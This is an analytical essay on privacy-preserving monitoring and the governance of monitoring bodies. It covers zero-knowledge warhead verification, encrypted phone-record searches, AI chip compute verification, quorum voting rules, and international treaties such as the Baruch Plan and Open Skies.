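Another way to protect privacy is to monitor objects instead of people. In *Surveil things, not people*, Christiano (2018) starts from a worry much like Bostrom's, that one person with an equal share of the world's resources might someday be able to destroy the world easily. One way to monitor objects would be to tag all advanced equipment and whatever people make with it, while leaving ordinary tools alone. Police would still have to look for anyone building untagged equipment, but a secret industry would probably need hundreds of workers and be easier to notice than a lone plotter.

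Tagging would suit DNA synthesizers and AI chips but would be useless against easy nukes, which need no advanced equipment. It also might not protect people's privacy well, since a log of what a synthesizer made is also a log of what its users were doing. An agency that had to approve every use of advanced equipment would have great power over the economy even if it knew nothing about anyone's private life.

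### Checking a warhead without learning its design

Nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia have tracked deployed weapons by counting the missiles, submarines and bombers that carry them. A treaty that also limited warheads in storage would need a way to tell whether a sealed container held a real warhead. Otherwise a country could dismantle fakes and keep the real ones. But measuring a warhead directly would reveal design secrets, which might help other countries build bombs.

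One solution is an information barrier, a device that measures the warhead but keeps the measurements hidden and shows only a green or red light. The owner has to be sure the device doesn't leak the measurements, and the inspector has to be sure the owner hasn't rigged it to show green. Each side's precautions make the device more complicated and harder for the other to trust.

A simpler test checks only a few agreed properties. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on a system to confirm that plutonium was present, that it met a minimum mass, and that its isotopes were within set limits. But a cheater could learn from such a list exactly what a fake must contain.

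*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, proposes comparing each warhead with a template, a reference warhead that both sides accept as real. The comparison uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

Alice has two small bags of marbles. She wants to prove to Bob that the bags hold the same number without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts the marbles. If all nine pairs match, he can be fairly confident about the tenth, because a single rigged pair would have had only a one-in-ten chance of going uncounted.

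Alice then empties one bag into each of the last two buckets, and Bob counts the totals. Suppose each bucket started with 5,417 marbles and each bag held 30. Bob finds 5,447 in both, so he knows the bags match. He never saw the starting number, so he can't work out how many marbles each bag held.

For warheads, neutrons take the place of marbles. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, used detectors filled with a gel in which passing neutrons create visible bubbles. Suppose a neutron beam makes 1,000 bubbles in a detector when nothing is in the way, but only 400 when the reference warhead is. The owner secretly preloads the detector with 600 bubbles. If the inspector puts it behind an identical warhead, the total will be about 1,000, the same as with nothing in the way. A fake that let more neutrons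 through might bring the total to 1,100.

The inspection would run as follows:

1. The two sides agree on a reference warhead, perhaps one that the inspector picks from a missile in service. The owner declares that the other warheads are identical to it.
2. In private, the owner preloads a set of detectors for each warhead, at many angles and neutron energies.
3. The inspector names an angle and an energy, and the owner brings out the detectors for that combination.
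4. The inspector decides at random which detectors go behind which warhead, including the reference.
5. Both sides watch the exposure and count the bubbles. The inspector can ask for more rounds.

The random choice in step 4 is the main protection against cheating. An owner could preload detectors to match a fake, but they might end up behind the real reference warhead and give the wrong total. Suppose there are *n* objects, of which one is the real reference and the rest are identical fakes with matching detectors. The real warhead gets its own detectors with probability 1/*n*. Otherwise something is mismatched, and the inspector overlooks it with a probability of at most β. The owner's chance of getting away with it is therefore at most

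1/*n* + β(1 − 1/*n*).

With ten objects and a β of 0.1, the probability is 19 percent. If the rounds are independent, three of them reduce it to about 0.7 percent.

Philippe and colleagues tested the method on aluminum and steel cubes, using seven detectors, one angle and one neutron energy. An arrangement identical to the reference gave counts that looked like random noise around the expected total. Three of the four fake arrangements were obvious, but the fourth, which had one aluminum cube in place of a steel one, was less clear. A matching object would produce a discrepancy that large about 1.3 percent of the time, so a real inspection would need a stricter test or more rounds. The experiment shows that the physics works on simple objects, but the team did not measure plutonium or a warhead.

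The secrecy also depends on the owner's honesty. If the owner presents a fake, the pattern of wrong counts can reveal something about the objects. Philippe and colleagues regard this as a possible deterrent to cheating, which seems reasonable, but an honest owner who preloaded the detectors incorrectly could also reveal secrets.

The method also cannot show that the template is a real warhead. If the template is a fake, identical fakes will pass every round. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) leaves this question open because a complete answer would require classified knowledge of who has had custody of a country's warheads.

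### Finding one phone among 150,000

The warhead method works when inspectors already have the object in front of them, but police often need to find an unknown person in a large set of records. In the "High Country Bandits" case, the FBI obtained records of about 150,000 phones that had been near at least one of three banks when it was robbed. One phone had been near all three during the robberies, and its owner was one of the robbers. The FBI also received the numbers of nearly 150,000 innocent people, and nobody outside the bureau knew what it did with those numbers.

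Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford (2016), in *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance*, show how several agencies could have found that phone without reading the other numbers:

1. A repository stores the phone numbers in encrypted form, under the keys of all the agencies. The encryption includes a random element, so the same phone looks different in each bank's records and nobody can match them yet.
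2. The first agency removes its own layer of encryption from every record and adds a layer of another type, using a temporary key. The other agencies' layers still hide the number.
3. The remaining agencies do the same in turn. The random element is now gone, so identical phone numbers have identical codes.
4. The agencies look for codes that appear in all the lists. If there are far more than they expected, any agency can delete its temporary key, and nobody will be able to read the results.
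5. If the number is reasonable, the agencies decrypt only the matching codes.

A small example shows how the second type of encryption works. Three agencies have the temporary keys 3, 5 and 7. Each agency encrypts a number by raising it to the power of its own key, dividing by 23 and keeping the remainder. For phone 7, the first agency gets 7³ = 343, which leaves a remainder of 21. The second turns 21 into 14, and the third turns 14 into 19. The agencies see only the last column of this table.

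| Bank | Phones nearby | Final codes, in numerical order |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2, 5, 6, 7 | 12, 15, 18, 19 |
| Second | 3, 7, 10 | 16, 17, 19 |
| Third | 5, 7, 8 | 13, 15, 19 |

Only code 19 appears in all three lists. To decrypt it, the agencies use the powers 15, 9 and 19, which undo 3, 5 and 7. This turns 19 into 20, then 5, then 7, which identifies the suspect's phone. The agencies can see that another phone, with code 15, was near two of the banks, but they cannot tell whose it was unless all three agree to decrypt it. Anyone could break a code with numbers this small by trying every possibility, so real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long.

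A test with 150,000 encrypted records and three servers took 10.5 minutes. If the time grows in proportion to the number of records, the same servers would take about 13 months for 8 billion, or about a day with 400 times as much hardware. The extra computation that encryption requires is therefore not a serious obstacle to searching the whole world's phone numbers. Analyzing everyone's video in encrypted form would take much more computation.

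Segal and colleagues also designed a method for tracing a suspect's contacts. If each person has 30 contacts, a search three steps out from the suspect covers about 27,000 people, nearly all of them innocent. The phone companies send these people's phone numbers in encrypted form, and the agencies look for numbers that also appear in other evidence. To keep the search from spreading too far, the agencies do not trace contacts through very popular numbers, such as a pizza restaurant's. In one test, a search that returned 27,338 encrypted numbers took less than two minutes.

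These protections assume that everyone follows the protocol, that the phone companies don't secretly help an agency, and that at least one agency refuses to collude with the others. If all the agencies collude, they can decrypt everything. Segal and colleagues suggest using three agencies, one for each branch of government, but a ruler who controlled all three branches would have all the keys.

### What a proof about AI chips would reveal

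For AI chips, the equivalent of a green light would be a proof that no training run on a declared set of chips had exceeded an agreed number of operations. The inspector would learn which chips the proof covered, what the limit was, and whether the owner had kept to it.

Ansari notes that cloud companies already record what hardware each customer uses and for how long, how the chips are connected, and how much power they draw. Nvidia's H100 also has built-in counters for operations, memory use and traffic between chips. A rival who could read all of this might learn a lot about how a laboratory trains its models.

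Ansari describes a simpler scheme in which a cloud company adds up each customer's chip-hours and raises a warning as the total nears a limit, without looking at the customer's data or code. A customer could evade this by dividing the work among several companies. The companies could in principle use secure multiparty computation to add up the customer's total use without seeing each other's records, but only if the customer used the same verified identity with each company.

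Cryptography can prove that a calculation used a particular reading, but not that the reading was accurate. Ansari warns that the H100's counters are a weak basis for governance because Nvidia designed them for debugging and software can access them through the chip's firmware.

Daley proposes that agreements on AI meet a standard he calls filterability. The monitoring system should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, rather than rely on inspectors' promises to ignore what they don't need. The inspected country should be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Before the system is used, experts should specify what it could reveal beyond compliance and test how much leaks when someone asks repeated questions or combines the answers with other data. This would be a practical way to ease the trade-off between transparency and security.

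Daley cites recent experiments on minimal disclosure that demonstrated a way to measure and reduce leakage in six narrow verification tasks. He cautions that these results do not show that a whole inspection system could keep its secrets from a hostile state, and he calls it a conjecture that monitoring of advanced AI could do so. A filter also cannot control what a country's intelligence services learn from other sources.

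The experiments are still useful because they give negotiators a measured leak to discuss. Negotiators could at least learn which of two designs leaks less, and in Coe and Vaynman's model a smaller leak can make a deal possible.

### Who chooses the question

Cryptography can restrict a search to the question its designers wrote, but it can't ensure that the question is a good one. Segal and colleagues' method would find a phone that had been near three protests as easily as one that had been near three robbed banks. Trask and colleagues write that one must always ask "ideal for whom?" about an ideal flow of information, and they admit that a malicious operator could use perfect encryption to study people and then manipulate them.

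Segal and colleagues' openness principle requires that any procedure using private information about people who aren't under suspicion be unclassified, and that citizens be able to challenge it. This works well for investigating bank robberies, but in Bostrom's easy nukes scenario, anyone could learn how to make the bomb from a public description of what the software looks for.

Zero-knowledge proofs offer a partial solution. Garfinkel describes work by Joshua Kroll showing that an agency can often prove it is still following an approved procedure without publishing the details. But somebody has to read the procedure to approve it, and everyone else has to trust them. Requiring several parties to consent before anyone changes the procedure or releases data would help only if some of them were willing to refuse.

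Both sides must also trust the equipment. The warhead inspection handles this fairly well because the detectors contain no electronics that either side could tamper with, and the inspector chooses which ones to use and can take some of the others home to test. An AI chip has billions of transistors, so this laboratory demonstration is a weak precedent for inspecting one. Daley recommends that rival countries test monitoring tools together before they negotiate. An international group of scientists did this for two decades before the nuclear test-ban treaty, but that is much too slow for AI.

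### When harmless answers add up

A system that gives only yes-or-no answers can still reveal a great deal if the operator is allowed to ask enough questions. Each answer can halve the list of possible people, so 33 well-chosen questions are enough to identify one person among everyone alive (2³³ is about 8.6 billion). An operator who could choose the lists in Segal and colleagues' protocol might also compare the phones at a protest with a list containing only one person's number. The size of the overlap, zero or one, would reveal whether that person had been there without anyone having to decrypt anything.

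Differential privacy is the usual defense against repeated statistical queries. It adds random noise to each answer, so that including or leaving out one person's data changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of *e*^ε. If ε is 0.1, that factor is about 1.1, and one answer reveals very little about anybody. After 50 such answers, the limit rises to *e*⁵, or about 148. The system therefore needs a total budget for queries and must stop answering when it runs out.

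Differential privacy prevents any one person's data from noticeably changing the answer to a query. It therefore works for counting how many people in a city have a disease, but is poorly suited to finding a terrorist. A search for individuals needs other limits, such as a minimum size for each list, a cap on the number of searches, and a permanent log of them. These limits protect people only if the operator can't remove them on its own.

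### Searching for threats that nobody has described

In all the methods that reveal least, the searcher starts with a definite question. The warhead inspector has a template, and the FBI knew when and where the robberies had taken place. A body looking for any preparation for mass destruction, by any method, would have neither. Its software would have to classify behavior as suspicious or not, and whoever ran it would keep revising the standard as new technologies appeared.

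Encryption would still help with such a search. Software could examine everyone's data and release only the records it flagged, so most people's records would stay hidden. At the error rate in the earlier example, however, investigators would have to open the files of 8 million innocent people to find fewer than 8,000 plotters. Investigators could not clear someone from the flag alone. They would need to see what the person had been doing, which is the information the encryption was supposed to protect.

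Checking the software's judgment can also expose private information. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that assesses whether an employee is fit for duty. An employer who wants to verify the assessment might expose the sensitive information behind it. Ideally, a check would be short and reveal only whether the assessment was sound, but the paper notes that theorists have proved limits on short checks for some computations that depend on outside sources. An auditor checking whether a monitoring system had flagged someone fairly could face a similar choice between seeing too much and trusting the system without verification.

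Structured transparency is therefore best suited to narrower monitoring tasks, such as counting warheads, measuring training runs or comparing DNA orders. It could make a High-tech Panopticon less intrusive for most people most of the time, but it could not hide much from an operator who is allowed to look for anything.

### The archive as a target

Outsiders can also steal what a monitoring body collects. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* reports that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek left a database of more than a million log entries, including users' chat histories, open to anyone on the internet without a password. A world monitoring body would presumably be more careful, but its archive would also be a target for capable intelligence services.

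Splitting the keys among several agencies makes theft harder. If each of three agencies had an independent 10 percent chance of losing its key, the chance of losing all three would be one in a thousand. If they all used the same software, one flaw might expose every key, and the chance of losing all three could be close to 10 percent. A thief could also copy the encrypted archive and wait years for the keys or for a better way to break the encryption.

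Segal and colleagues' protocol would not stop a rogue agent from altering the phone companies' records to incriminate someone, though they suggest that zero-knowledge proofs could. Without such a safeguard, strong privacy could make a forgery harder to detect, because few people would be able to see the records around it.

A monitoring body protects secrets most reliably by never collecting them. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* describes a method that never measures the secret design, so nobody has to hide measurements of it. An AI inspectorate could come close to this by leaving the raw logs with the chips' owners and keeping only the proofs. It would then have to trust the owners not to destroy evidence, or else store a digital fingerprint of each log, which would expose later changes without revealing the contents.

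Deleting data quickly also limits the damage from a theft, but it leaves the monitoring body without old records to check when it learns of a new threat. If scientists discovered a new way to make a pathogen, for example, a body that had kept ten years of laboratory records could search them for anyone who had already tried it. Officials have stronger reasons to keep everything when they know less about the threat they are looking for.

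## Dividing control of the monitoring body

Splitting encryption keys among several agencies protects people only if at least one agency would refuse an improper request. Members of a committee that runs a monitoring body can likewise stop one another from abusing the system, but they can also block its use when someone really is preparing an attack. Governments argued over this problem in 1946 while trying to decide who should control the atomic bomb.

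### The Baruch Plan

On June 14, 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American proposal for controlling atomic energy to a new United Nations commission. In his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he called for an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every atomic activity "potentially dangerous to world security" and license and inspect the rest. The authority would survey the world's uranium and thorium, run all plants that made bomb material in dangerous quantities, and be the only body allowed to research atomic explosives.

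Baruch thought inspection would be easier if the Authority owned the plants. If only the Authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, then any such plant run by anyone else would be a clear sign of a violation, and inspectors wouldn't have to work out what its owner intended. He also wanted the Authority to lead the world in atomic knowledge, because otherwise it might not recognize misuse. He said openly that this lead would give it great power.

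One safeguard was to spread the plants and stockpiles around the world. The idea came from an earlier State Department report by a group that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) explain in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that the group wanted a "strategic balance" of facilities, so that no country would be far ahead of the others if the Authority collapsed.

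But a country could also seize the plants on its own soil. Baruch estimated that it might then produce a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. He concluded that punishment had to be swift and certain. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto a punishment, including its own. Baruch wanted to end that veto in atomic matters. According to TIME, delegates praised his speech in public, but in private many called the veto clause "unrealistic."

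The Soviet Union had good reason to want its veto. When the 12-member commission voted on Baruch's proposals in December, ten members voted in favor, and only the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. On March 5, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, told the Security Council that the control body would have a majority whose goodwill his country could not count on, and that the Soviet Union would not let such a body decide the fate of its economy (UN, 1947).

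The order of the steps also favored the United States, giving it what Zaidi and Dafoe call a "hidden U.S. veto." The Soviet Union would have to reveal its uranium resources at the start, while the United States would keep its bombs until the system was working. If Washington didn't like how things were going, it could pull out partway after learning a lot and giving up little. Soviet foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov called the plan a device for preserving the American monopoly, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*.

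Gromyko's counterproposal put disarmament first, requiring countries to destroy all atomic bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect. At the time, only the United States had any. The veto would remain, and each country would punish violators under its own laws. In November 1946 Stalin also approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies, but they would operate within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

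A better voting rule probably would not have saved the plan. Stalin had begun a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko concluded decades later that Stalin would never have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe think that by the middle of 1946 the United States was negotiating only for propaganda, and that the Soviet Union had similar motives. They also think the veto was probably strategically worthless, because the only real penalty for a great power was war, which other countries could threaten without a vote. According to a US government history published by OSTI, an office of the Energy Department, the plan was a dead letter by early 1947.

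Baruch was still right that a veto can protect violators. In October 2017 a joint investigation by the UN and the world's chemical weapons inspectorate found that the Syrian government had used sarin. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the investigation's renewal the next month. In 2018 the inspectorate's members voted 82 to 24 to let its staff assign blame for chemical attacks in Syria. Russia could not veto that decision, but it could still block punishment by the Security Council.

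### Five votes out of seven

A quorum, the minimum number of independent parties whose consent a system needs before it acts, offers a compromise between giving everyone a veto and letting a bare majority decide. Suppose seven governments run a monitoring body, and five must agree before it opens someone's files or sends the police. Over some period, each government has a 10 percent chance of capture by someone who would abuse the system. If these captures are independent, the chance of at least five is

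21 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9² + 7 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9 + 0.1⁷ ≈ 0.00018,

or about 0.018 percent. But any three members can now block a justified request, perhaps because they doubt the evidence or want to protect an ally. If each has an independent 20 percent chance of refusing, the request fails about 15 percent of the time.

The third column of this table adds a 2 percent chance that a single event captures all seven governments.

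| Votes needed | Chance of abuse if captures are independent | Chance of abuse with the shared risk added | Chance that a justified request fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 53% | 0.001% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 0.27% | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| 5 | 0.018% | 2.0% | 15% |
| 6 | 0.0006% | 2.0% | 42% |
| 7 | 0.00001% | 2.0% | 79% |

The shared risk is more than 100 times as large as the chance of five separate captures. It could come from a flaw in software that all seven governments use, or from one country strong enough to pressure the other six. With that risk included, raising the quorum from four to seven reduces the chance of abuse only from 2.3 to 2.0 percent, but increases the share of justified requests the body fails to act on from 3 to 79 percent. Beyond four votes, members would gain more from using different software, suppliers and staff than from requiring another vote. The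 number of members can also be misleading, as in the vote on the Baruch Plan, when the ten governments in favor looked to Soviet officials more like one bloc than ten independent governments.

Members may also refuse requests as a group. Under a five-vote rule, three allies among the seven members who always refuse together effectively have a veto, even though the charter doesn't mention one. If they refuse 20 percent of the time, the body rejects 22 percent of justified requests instead of 15 percent.

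A charter can require different numbers of votes for different actions. Under the treaty banning nuclear tests, which is not yet in force, 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council would have to approve an on-site inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country can demand a "challenge inspection" of another, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council votes within 12 hours to stop it. Yet no country requested one in the convention's first 25 years, so making inspections easy to approve doesn't guarantee that countries will request them.

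It makes sense to require fewer votes for an inspection than for a punishment, because a mistaken inspection usually does less harm. The difference in harm is smaller if inspectors would learn military secrets. Shutting down a monitoring system might require even fewer votes, but if one vote were enough, a captured member could stop the monitoring just before an attack.

### Building the voting rules into chips

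A quorum requirement in a charter protects people only if the staff obey it. Hardware could enforce such a requirement. In a ruleset-based flexHEG agreement, for example, AI chips accept only properly signed rules. In an appendix to their report, Aarne and Petrie compare ways of deciding whose signatures to require.

In the basic design, a small group of "approvers," probably major states or blocs, must all sign every change, so each can veto a rule aimed at itself. But the rules will be only as strict as the most risk-tolerant approver wants, and negotiations may be too slow to keep up with AI. Smaller countries could share a single approver's seat, which would give them a reason to join.

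Alternatively, a change could need *k* votes out of *n*. If a state lacked the votes to block a change, the others might slow down the type of chip it relied on, perhaps to make it share its technology. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to demand enough votes to block any change. They put that number at *n* − *k*, but it should be *n* − *k* + 1. If a change needs five votes out of seven, for example, two opponents still leave five votes in favor, so blocking it takes three. They add that states might accept letting a supermajority overrule one of them, as long as none could predict which one.

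Each update would also expire, perhaps after three months, and a chip would lock if its owner had not installed a newer one. Otherwise owners could keep running old, looser rules. But if the approvers could not agree on a new update, every chip could lock. An approver could refuse to sign until the others made concessions. One that had secretly disabled the locks on its own chips could let everyone else's chips lock.

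To prevent this, extending the current rules could require signatures from only some of the approvers. If one signature were enough, a state could publicly approve stricter rules and then secretly extend the old ones for its own data centers. If two of three signatures were needed, any two approvers could threaten to let the rules expire unless the third met their demands. Chips could prove which version of the rules they were running, although a state might claim to have lost any that sent no proof. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's signing key in a secure device that numbers every signature, so that nobody could secretly approve two conflicting versions. The details would need more research.

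The threat of a shutdown would be weaker if chips fell back on a guaranteed minimum instead of locking. This "baseline ruleset" would allow small-scale computing whatever the approvers decided, so nobody could use the chips to ban a small AI model everywhere. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights. Countries might be more willing to accept majority voting if they kept the baseline even when outvoted. But major states would probably not accept being excluded indefinitely from frontier research, and the baseline would be hard to build into early versions of the hardware.

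A ratchet would go further by allowing rules only to become looser. A simple way to create one is to make updates optional, since owners would install only those that gave them more freedom. This would prevent approvers from later adding an intrusive reporting requirement, but also from forcing owners to fix a security flaw. The original rules would also have to be strict enough to cover dangers that nobody had discovered yet. Aarne and Petrie imagine governments adopting such rules after a major AI accident, banning all large computations at first and then adding exceptions for those they knew to be safe. Even then, better algorithms might eventually make computations below the limit dangerous.

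A monitoring body could borrow several of these rules. Its permission to search could expire, its charter could put some information permanently off limits, and a ratchet could let its powers shrink but never grow. Expiry would work differently here, because when permission lapses, the monitoring stops and the people being watched carry on as usual. This protects their freedom, but it would also give a state planning an attack a reason to block renewal. A ratchet would suit a registry of AI chips, whose founders know what they want to count, but not a body looking for weapons that nobody has invented yet.

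### A charter with an end date

The philosopher William MacAskill proposes a time limit for a whole institution, an international project to build AGI. Such a project is not an inspectorate, but it shares a danger with one. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that if AI progress became fast and concentrated enough, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. Designing a good permanent constitution for such a body would be very hard, so MacAskill proposes that the founders adopt interim rules and agree on a date to replace them. A draft treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets that date at five years after AGI or 2045, whichever comes first.

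MacAskill's model is Intelsat, the international satellite organization. Its interim agreement of 1964 gave the American member about 61 percent of the votes. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped every member's share at 40 percent. So a dominant founder can accept less power when an interim charter ends. But Intelsat carried telephone calls and television, and could not coerce anyone. If an institution gave its operator a decisive advantage before the interim charter expired, the operator could ignore the deadline. A monitoring body would therefore need a short interim charter that expired while its members could still shut the body down.

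The charter would also have to specify what happens to the files. Section 702 collection has outlasted the law that authorized it, and a world body could keep its archive for much longer unless the charter required it to delete the files or return them to their owners.

Forethought recommends giving countries fixed, weighted votes. If votes depended on population, a country could gain power by creating digital citizens or using robots to raise huge numbers of children. If every country had one vote, about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as many votes per person as the United States. Fixed weights avoid both problems, but Forethought concedes that they could become very unfair as populations changed.

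Population growth is a less immediate worry for an inspectorate, but fixed voting weights would also stop a government from gaining votes by increasing the number of countries it controls. In 1945, for example, the Soviet Union obtained separate UN seats for Ukraine and Belarus, which it ruled.

The draft treaty ties votes to equity. The United States would have 52 percent, and eight other founding members, including Britain, Japan and Germany, would share 15 percent. Another 10 percent would be reserved for countries in good standing, and other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 percent, though only countries could vote. The United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would require two-thirds of the votes and, according to the proposal's summary, the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members.

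The treaty text leaves out that second condition, which may matter a great deal. If companies bought all of the 23 percent and their shares didn't count in votes, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 percent, enough to make major decisions alone. If the founders' agreement were also required, the United States would have to persuade five of the other eight founders.

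The proposal also has physical safeguards. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and six of the nine would have to cooperate to unlock them. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the project's data centers, half of which would be in the United States. These measures are meant to stop the United States from seizing the project after it succeeds. They could matter more than the voting rules, because a government that stopped obeying the treaty would still need other founders to help unlock the weights.

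MacAskill gives the United States a majority because he doubts that it would join otherwise. That may be realistic, but Chinese or Russian officials would probably see the project much as Gromyko saw the Baruch Plan. Forethought also argues that most of the benefit of sharing control comes from moving from one ruler to a coalition of democracies, and that including every country adds much less. This argument, which is about whose values should guide a powerful AI, is less convincing for a body that monitors everyone, because billions of people outside the coalition would have no vote on how the body used its information about them.

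### Many monitors instead of one

Another approach is to let the parties watch one another without a central operator. President Eisenhower proposed in 1955 that the United States and the Soviet Union photograph each other's territory from the air. The Soviets rejected this as spying, but in 1992 NATO and former Warsaw Pact countries signed the Open Skies Treaty, which took effect in 2002. Each member had to accept a quota of unarmed flights over its whole territory at short notice. Officials from the observed country flew on the plane, and members tested the cameras beforehand to ensure they would not show details smaller than 30 centimeters.

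Under the Open Skies Treaty, any member could buy copies of the photographs from any flight, so a small country without spy satellites could see the same images of a Russian base that the United States saw. Because no central staff chose the targets or decided who could see the results, there was little central power for anyone to seize.

The members completed more than 1,500 flights before rivalry between the treaty's two strongest members led both to leave. The United States accused Russia of restricting flights over Kaliningrad and near Georgia, and left in November 2020. Russia then asked the remaining members to promise not to pass their images to the United States, did not get the assurances it wanted, and left in December 2021. Sharing images had made the system fairer, but it also meant that a country that no longer accepted flights might still get images from its allies. The United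 States lost little intelligence by leaving because it had excellent satellites, but smaller members lost a source they could not easily replace.

The global network that monitors for nuclear tests has a center in Vienna and a planned total of 337 stations and laboratories, about 90 percent of which are operating. The network detects vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and atmosphere, and radioactive material in the air, and it detected all six of North Korea's announced tests. The center shares nearly all its information with member states, including raw data and its own analysis, and they decide for themselves whether an event was a nuclear test. Someone who took control of the center could not easily hide an explosion, because governments could check its conclusions against the raw data and their own instruments.

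Countries can still interrupt the flow of data. After a deadly explosion at a Russian missile test site in August 2019, several Russian radiation-monitoring stations temporarily stopped transmitting. Sharing raw data among all members may also be harder for other kinds of monitoring. Recordings of ground vibrations reveal little unrelated information, so members can share them without much risk. If every government received raw data from every AI laboratory, each could learn trade and military secrets. The cryptographic limits on data would help, but members would then have less raw evidence for checking the center's work.

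The science-fiction writer David Brin applied the idea of mutual monitoring to individuals in *The Transparent Society* (1998). He describes two cities full of cameras. In one, only the police can see the pictures. In the other, anyone can look through any camera, including those in police headquarters. Brin expects cameras to spread whatever the law says, so he thinks people are best protected if they can watch the authorities in return.

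Some evidence supports this. In 2020 a teenager's video of George Floyd's death contradicted the Minneapolis police department's first account and helped convict the officer who killed him. But a court had to be willing to punish the officer. The security researcher Bruce Schneier has made a similar objection to Brin's argument. He argues that if a police officer and a citizen learn the same amount about each other, the officer gains more, because the officer can arrest the citizen.

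Access is also more useful to those who can analyze what they see. A government with large data centers could search a billion camera feeds, while most people could watch only a few. Opening laboratories completely would also be dangerous, since a live feed could teach viewers how to make a pathogen. Brin's idea is easier to apply to the operator of a monitoring system than to everyone it watches. Every member could see a log of each search, including who requested it and why, with personal details encrypted.

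### Who may pull the switch

A 2026 proposal called the Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy combines a shared body with mutual monitoring. An international organization would gather most of the world's advanced AI computing in a few closely watched facilities. It could restrict a rule-breaking country's access to AI models and eventually to computing. Member states would also monitor the facilities themselves, and a minority of states, perhaps 30 percent, could shut down computing remotely. As a last resort, a state could bomb the facilities, which would be built far from cities. Member states could therefore act even if someone had captured the organization.

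In a group of seven, a 30 percent threshold requires three votes. On the earlier assumptions, a justified shutdown would fail 0.5 percent of the time, and the chance of three members being captured independently would be 2.6 percent. This may be a reasonable balance, because a wrongful shutdown would be less harmful than a wrongful takeover. But three allied members could threaten a shutdown to extract concessions, especially once hospitals and power grids depended on AI.

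Concentrating the chips at a few sites would make them easier to watch and to destroy, but the host countries would have more to gain by seizing them. Oppenheimer's group had wanted to spread atomic plants among countries for that reason. The threat of bombing the sites would not give all states an equal check on the hosts, because only some states have the necessary missiles, and few would dare to use them against a host with nuclear weapons.

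Having many monitors doesn't help if they cooperate in abuse. According to documents that Edward Snowden leaked, British officials agreed in 2007 to let the NSA keep and analyze the phone numbers and email addresses of Britons whose data it had collected incidentally. A country may get information about its own citizens from a trusted ally when its own laws would make that information harder to collect. Rivals are less likely to share such information, but more likely to withdraw from the monitoring body.

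Monitors may also disagree about whether there is a threat. Suppose five states independently watch for a secret weapons program. Each has a 40 percent chance of detecting a real one and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when there is none.

| Rule for acting | Real program triggers action | False alarm triggers action |
|---|---|---|
| Any one state may act | 92% | 23% |
| Three must detect it independently | 32% | 0.1% |

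Letting one state's suspicion justify bombing could allow false alarms to start wars, but most secret programs would survive if three states had to reach the same conclusion separately. As a compromise, the state that raises the alarm could show the others its evidence, though that may expose a spy or reveal how well its satellites work. The others may also remain unconvinced. The Security Council did not authorize an invasion of Iraq after the United States presented its evidence to the Council in February 2003.
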